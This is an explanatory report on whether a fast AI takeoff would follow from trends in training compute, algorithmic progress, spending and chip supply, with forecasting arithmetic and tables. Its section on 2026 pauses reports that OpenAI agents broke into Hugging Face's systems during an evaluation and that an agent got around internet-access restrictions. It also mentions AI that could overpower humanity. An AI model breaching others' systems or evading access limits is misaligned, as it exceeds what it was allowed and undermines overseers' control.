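# Would a fast AI takeoff follow from existing trends in compute and algorithms?

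## What would it mean for a fast takeoff to follow from existing trends?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a minor part of human intellectual work to AI that surpasses people at all of it. The takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s both wrote about machines that would surpass their makers. For decades nobody could quantify the idea, but researchers can now measure how much computing power goes into AI systems, how quickly the methods improve and, less precisely, how capable the systems are.

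A fast takeoff follows from existing trends if extending the trends in compute and algorithms is enough to produce one. Extending them could mean that the trend lines continue unchanged, or that the process behind them continues, which could steepen the lines because AI systems do a growing part of AI research.

### Compute, algorithms and their product

These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written FLOP. The essay *Continuous doesn't mean slow* uses an estimate of about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

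More compute gives better models. A scaling law is a measured relation in which a model's error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Each tenfold increase in compute typically removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still remove. Equal proportional gains therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor each time, which is why people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, for instance in guessing the next word of a text, but not which jobs the model will be able to do.

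The other input is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers combine the two inputs into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a later one with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and algorithms that are five times as efficient. Physical compute has grown tenfold, so effective compute has grown fiftyfold. The two gains add when measured in orders of magnitude (1 + 0.7 = 1.7).

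Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, splits physical compute once more, into the operations a dollar buys and the dollars spent:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole, so slower growth in spending can offset faster progress in algorithms, and vice versa.

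The formula assumes that every algorithmic advance simply reduces the compute needed, so that some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to reach human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Anyone who thinks that present methods lack some ability no matter how much compute they use will not accept effective compute as a measure of the remaining distance to human-level AI. The factors are also not fully independent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and rather small ones at low compute.

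### Two yardsticks of ability

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. To find out what comes out, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark makes a poor long-run measure: weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

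score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can fit all the abilities and difficulties together, and Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They put neither dates nor compute into the fit, so a trend over time in the results is a finding and not something they built in.

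Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

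The evaluation organisation METR introduced the time horizon in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often one half. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares this measure with the ECI. The ECI can combine many benchmarks because its scale isn't tied to an outside quantity, but this also makes its scores hard to interpret. The time horizon is easier to interpret, though critics question whether the concept applies beyond software tasks.

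Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the two agree fairly well. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), and each additional point multiplied the time horizon by about 40. A score that rises by the same number of points every year therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. On a linear axis, the time horizon curves steeply upward even when this growth is steady. Acceleration would mean that the score gains more points per year, or that the time horizon doubles more quickly.

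### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into three categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a note by Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Under these categories, a two-year takeoff is moderate, although this report calls it fast.

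In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier one. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, since doubling in four years means growth averaging about 19 per cent a year. A fast takeoff by this standard would have almost no precedent. Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past output and found only two apparent cases where a doubling was not preceded by another over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

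Output is a useful measure because statisticians already track it, but it may reflect AI progress late. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no large effect on the economy until shortly before it transforms everything. That takeoff would count as fast if measured by output, but slow if measured by AI's capabilities.

Davidson instead measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median in his simulations was about three years. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed, but employers need not have actually automated the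 work. Davidson concedes that starting at 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might get AI to 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent it might already have changed the world. His measure ends when AI matches human professionals, and he allowed less than a year more for AI to far surpass them.

Chan and colleagues, who include academics as well as staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, define an intelligence explosion rather than a takeoff. They mean an acceleration, driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. They contrast this with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. In a note, they leave a precise test to future work.

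The same history can be a fast takeoff under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold every year, and that four orders of magnitude separate AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks from AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is four, although he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The transition then takes four years, which is fast or close to it by elapsed time. It is not an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, because each year brings one year's worth of progress. A higher constant rate would shorten the transition but leave that ratio at one.

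Christiano's test falls in between, as arithmetic in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times it, which takes the total from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so over those four years the total grew from about 1.01 to 2. This is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. Annual tripling of AI output is therefore roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.

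If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would come sooner, in the year AI went from half of human output to twice human output. Total output would have grown by only about half over the preceding four years, and ordinary growth of a few per cent a year could not raise that to a doubling. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the growth rate of AI output never changed. The economy would accelerate only because a fast-growing part of it came to outweigh the rest. According to the reply, the actual course would probably be slower, partly because people and AI systems complement each other and produce more together than the sum of their separate outputs.

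### Speed and continuity

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from whether it comes smoothly or in jumps, but older discussions conflated the two. Christiano's essay, for example, opens with a choice between "a breakthrough within a small group", which it labels fast takeoff, and a continuous acceleration.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes a discontinuity from an intelligence explosion. It defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in ability, well beyond a projection of the earlier trend. In its classification, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects both. Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, though he thinks the economy would still come to double every few weeks or months.

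Smooth progress can therefore become very fast. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes recent AI progress as continuous and fairly predictable, and does not particularly predict a break. It still says that AI could go from the level of an expert AI researcher to being able to overpower humanity in less than a year, because so many copies of it could work on improving AI.

A takeoff that lasts decades might also include one abrupt gain. A laboratory could produce such a gain with familiar methods if it used a hundred times more compute for its next model after years of small increases. Smooth progress so far is therefore weak evidence that a takeoff would be slow, and a sudden rise in scores is weak evidence that AI has changed in kind.

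### Three claims to keep apart

People who expect a fast takeoff from existing trends may mean different things. The most modest claim is that effective compute will keep multiplying by the same factor each year, and that this constant growth is enough for AI to cross the remaining distance within a few years. Such a takeoff could be fast under a definition based on elapsed time and, if the growth rate is high enough, under Christiano's test, but never under a definition based on acceleration. Whether the claim is true depends on the growth rate, the distance and how long the growth can last. Constant growth also takes effort to sustain. Chan and colleagues note that researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have had to put in more and more labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

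A stronger claim is that present methods are enough because progress will speed up. On this view, AI does more and more of the research, and the research produces better AI. If this is right, a takeoff could be fast by any of the definitions. High scores alone cannot support the claim, since constant growth produces them too. Support would require a steeper trend and some reason to think that AI caused it, because a burst of spending on compute would also steepen the trend.

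Others hold that a fast takeoff requires a new kind of AI. They think current methods will fail to reach some necessary ability however much compute they receive, and that scores on existing benchmarks could keep rising without revealing this failure. Someone who believes this may still expect a fast takeoff, even soon, but could not predict its date or speed from current trends.

The claim that a fast takeoff would follow from existing trends is not fully separate from the claim about AI-driven research. Davidson's framework assumes that human-level AI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that could drive an explosion. If AI systems built with today's methods discovered a different kind of AI, existing trends would have started the takeoff, but finishing it would depend on the new kind.

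## How fast are compute and algorithms improving, and can they keep it up?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026). At that rate, it doubles every five months and grows tenfold every 17 months. Algorithmic progress is far harder to measure. The usual figure is threefold a year, but published estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

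If the threefold estimate is right, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, and without any acceleration, it would take about three and a half years to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, if both trends last that long.

### Estimating training compute

AI companies seldom publish how much compute they use, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed reached in practice and the length of the training run. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to such estimates for notable models released up to May 2024. A model counted as notable if it was heavily cited, set a record on a well-known benchmark, had historical importance or was widely used. The growth rate depends on which models go into the fit.

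| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest to date at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest to date at release | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models to date | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

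Language models as a group grew so quickly because they started small. Around mid-2020 the largest of them caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and their growth slowed to the general pace. The estimated growth rate after 2018 depends on whether two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. Both used enormous compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. The researchers' estimate of 4.2 excludes them, and including them lowers it to 3.3.

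As a check, the researchers extrapolated from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a largest model of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. GPT-4 came out that month, at an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A forecaster in 2020 would have been less certain, since the data from before GPT-3 supported anything from threefold to sevenfold annual growth. The researchers also tried accelerating curves, but none fitted the notable models reliably better than steady exponential growth. They could not rule out an acceleration.

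According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Growth of fivefold a year from there would make the largest run of November 2026 eight or nine times bigger, but no public estimate confirms a run of that size. The fivefold figure is therefore well supported up to 2025 and partly an extrapolation after that.

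A company's total computing capacity is easier to observe. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into a seventeenfold rise in computing capacity over two years, or about fourfold a year. This growth made much larger training runs possible, but OpenAI may not have carried them out, since it also uses the capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

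### Spending, cheaper chips and longer runs

Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a log scale, more chips contributed about two fifths of the growth, longer runs a third and faster chips a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the directly measured 4.2-fold, because the records for many models lack at least one of the figures.

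Using more chips and running them for longer both raise the cost of training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The newer figure on Epoch AI's dashboard is 3.5-fold a year. The dashboard also shows that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the measured annual growth in compute, although the periods do not match exactly. On these figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Performance per dollar barely rose between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

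Longer runs will probably stop contributing soon. Suppose that a company needs a finished model on a fixed date and must decide how many years before that date, T, to begin training. A longer run performs more operations, but it uses the algorithms and chips of an earlier date. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

T × e<sup>−gT</sup>

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, fivefold growth in compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster,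 at greater expense. Faster algorithmic progress would bring the limit forward, since at sixfold a year the same formula gives a best length of less than six months.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Researchers infer the efficiency of algorithms from the gains that compute does not explain, because they cannot observe it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists infer technological progress from the economic growth that capital and labour do not explain. Estimates made this way also include every error in measuring the other inputs.

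The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper with Anson Ho as its lead author. It starts from a scaling law for the error L of a model with N adjustable numbers, trained on D units of text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite amount of text. The paper replaces N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a later model counts as if it were larger than it is and had trained on more text than it did. In a fit to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year.

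*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an overview revised in February 2026, compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is an executive's guess and the other concerns the cost of running models, whereas the 2024 paper concerns the cost of training them.

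Efficiency gains can also be estimated from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues used an ability scale to compare the compute behind equally able models from different years. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones, but broadly consistent with them.

A far higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate comes from a best-fit line through the models that used training compute most efficiently when they appeared. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

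Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the count leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Later models have also had more chances to train on material that resembles the benchmarks, and more of them use extra compute to reason before answering. These factors all exaggerate the fall in training compute. The MIRI figure is therefore a better guide to how fast competitors can copy the best models than to how fast the best models improve.

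Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that algorithmic progress is fast, at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Selection is one source of error. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, a statistical fit attributes gains from algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The estimate is too high if better algorithms tend to be used in smaller runs.

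The same article argues that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it. The trend would then be harder to extrapolate, because developers may run out of ways to select and improve text at a different time than they run out of new network designs.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023 by measuring individual improvements. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute.

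Their baseline was the LSTM, a leading network design for language before the transformer. Together, the later changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team then included estimates from other work for improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of dividing text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time. This brought the total reduction to about 76-fold, still some 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

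Scale could explain most of the gap. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes more compute with either design.

The mathematics is simple. For each design, the error that training can still remove falls as a power of compute C, with exponent a for the LSTM and a larger exponent b for the transformer. The compute advantage of the transformer is then proportional to

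C<sup>1 − a/b</sup>

which rises whenever compute does, even if nobody improves the transformer any further.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of text, gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and improvements that do not depend on scale give another 2.6-fold gain. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it in logarithmic terms. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all these changes together might give only a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

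The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. The same models stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. A steady historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that new algorithms will keep improving on today's models.

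The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from very small models to runs many orders of magnitude larger. The exact multipliers are sensitive to the exponents, although the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction. More careful tuning might also make LSTMs scale better than they did here. The study ends in 2023, includes no experiments on data and leaves out reasoning models, which other researchers have estimated to be worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute. It therefore explains the progress of the 2010s and early 2020s better than that of 2025 and 2026.

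### What follows if the trends are not independent

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute, though forecasts usually let physical compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at separate rates. The 63 per cent advantage is for compute growing 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the advantage rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same relation would give 15 per cent. A forecast that slows compute but keeps algorithms improving threefold a year would miss this slowdown in algorithmic progress.

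Limited compute could also keep researchers from noticing good ideas. An algorithm that looks only slightly better in a small test, or even looks worse, might be far better at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer may have to use a lot of compute to find out.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the usual formula, in which ability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, with an extreme alternative. In the alternative, better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before the models became much more capable. This is a limiting case and not a description of current AI, but the true relation may lie between the two. If algorithms do depend on compute in this way, a sudden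 increase in compute would speed up progress by allowing gains that existing algorithms cannot deliver at the present scale.

### Power, chips and data to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, which in turn used roughly ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. Epoch separately estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

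| Constraint | Supply or limit by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with data centres in several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion units of text or its equivalent | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
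| Delays within the computation | steps that chips must perform one after another | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on hardware that required 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so power demand would rise about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

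The assumed growth rate matters over six years. If training compute grew fivefold a year from the level of Llama 3.1, it would reach about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, three times the size of the run that Epoch AI considered likely to be possible. That is still within the ranges for all four constraints, but available power would have to fall in the more favourable part of its range.

Construction has gone faster than assumed in the 2024 analysis, which projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, although some of this may be outside the United States. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.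 A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Power may still run short later in the decade, but a lack of it had not stopped the growth by late 2026.

Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute, which grows fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Longer training runs cover part of the gap, and each new run has to use a larger share of the world's chips to cover the rest. Training compute therefore cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely unless chip production speeds up.

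The estimate for data has the widest range. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and may grow by half by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the usable supply. Much of this material is low quality, so the word count overstates how much a model can learn from it. Developers can also train on good text several times, with diminishing returns, or have AI systems write new text. The 2024 analysis excluded most of the possible gain from AI-written text from its figures.

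### Money and the share of world compute

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the expected AI investment of the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, at nearly 700 billion dollars for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a June projection by its researchers that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing investment after that, the companies would have to borrow, draw on reserves or raise money from shareholders. The same page puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at 38 billion dollars. At that price, the 6 gigawatts for the hypothetical 2030 run would cost about 230 billion dollars.

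Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly 50 billion dollars of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than 9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025. Investors committed 34.5 billion of this for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on 30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75 per cent interest, and the 4.5 billion it doesn't back pays 8.5 per cent. Google similarly backed the rent on the data centres.

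The article concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence supports little more than that. The guarantors earn money from the same expansion, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt both them and the borrower.

The size of the whole industry sets a harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half. The two companies can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

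To keep up fourfold growth, investment in AI would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Much of the growth in training compute comes from changes that cannot continue indefinitely. Training runs can lengthen only to about nine months, AI laboratories can take over other users' chips only until few are left, and investment can rise only so far as a share of the economy. Run length may reach its limit in 2027 and the laboratories' share of chips may reach its limit between 2028 and 2030, so a marked slowdown near the end of the decade is plausible even if no single shortage causes it.

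If budgets stopped growing, compute per run would rise only as fast as chips became cheaper. At 49 per cent a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months. Even that pace might slow, because chipmakers pay for research out of growing sales. Algorithmic progress could slow too, insofar as it depends on scale. If compute then grew 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved twofold, effective compute would triple each year, and Davidson's four orders of magnitude would take more than eight years. A takeoff at constant growth rates would therefore count as fast only if it were well under way before the slowdown.

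One reply is that compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because companies would still add new chips to those they already own. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden halt in 2029. Prices could also fall faster than the trend, since the price of an AI chip includes a large profit for its designer. If competition cut the cost of a training system by 60 per cent, the same budget would buy two and a half times as much compute. This one-time gain would equal a little over two years of growth at 49 per cent a year.

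The more ambitious reply is that AI will pay for its own expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the usual expectation that revenue growth of three- or fourfold a year will slow as such companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. Revenue growth would have to slow much less than usual to keep training compute on its present path into the 2030s. That could happen if AI took over a large part of the world's work, but then the growth of compute would depend on a takeoff that had already begun, so the trend since 2020 could not serve as independent evidence for a takeoff.

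### Pauses in 2026

Companies can decide not to train even when they have the power, chips and money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also announced in August that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

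A two-week pause hardly affects the trend, since compute that grows fivefold a year rises by only about 6 per cent in that time. In September, however, OpenAI halted further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. This time it set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

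## Do laboratories raise training compute smoothly or in steps?

Laboratories were raising their training compute unevenly long before the pauses of 2026. A company may use similar amounts of compute for several models and then make a compute step, using ten or a hundred times more for the next. Growth of fivefold a year is an average across companies that made their largest increases at different times, so it doesn't show these steps. A pause in training can make a company's next increase larger than usual, because data centres keep growing in the meantime.

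Trends are harder to read when training compute rises in steps. After a large step, AI progress can seem to accelerate even though average growth has not changed, and a new model can be several levels of ability above the one it replaces.

### The record of individual runs

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Change from the developer's previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | |
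| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 150× |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 70× |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 10× |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | unknown | probably a decrease |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3–5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | a small increase |

OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3. The others are outside estimates, and those for the 2025 models could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The total for GPT-4.5 is just the estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, the ratio that *Notes and updates on GPT-5* and other accounts give.

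OpenAI's training compute grew about 55-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 3.3-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. It probably fell after GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another increase of the earlier size would have required about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

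Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in post-training. Most language models had used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In late 2024, developers found that reinforcement learning could make models reason at length, and that tripling the small post-training budget now helped at least as much as tripling the much larger pre-training budget. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the results of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training before.

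OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training material and the compute for the necessary experiments, and a larger model needs more of all three. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding. So OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

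GPT-5 was typical of the best models of its time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Other companies trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly outperform the best ones. Growth in the largest training runs was therefore a poor guide to how much compute the most capable models used.

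Meanwhile, companies kept buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so its capacity grew while the final training run of its main model shrank. Growing capacity lets a company take a large step in training compute later, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because companies rarely publish these figures.

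### Why the increases come in blocks

The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results over fast connections, so a company cannot simply add a few each week wherever it finds them. It builds or rents a cluster, a large group of chips wired to work together, which usually becomes available in a few large blocks. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 3 opened with 100,000 H100s, each about three times as fast as an A100. With four times as many chips, the site had about twelve times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster, and most of it arrived within months.

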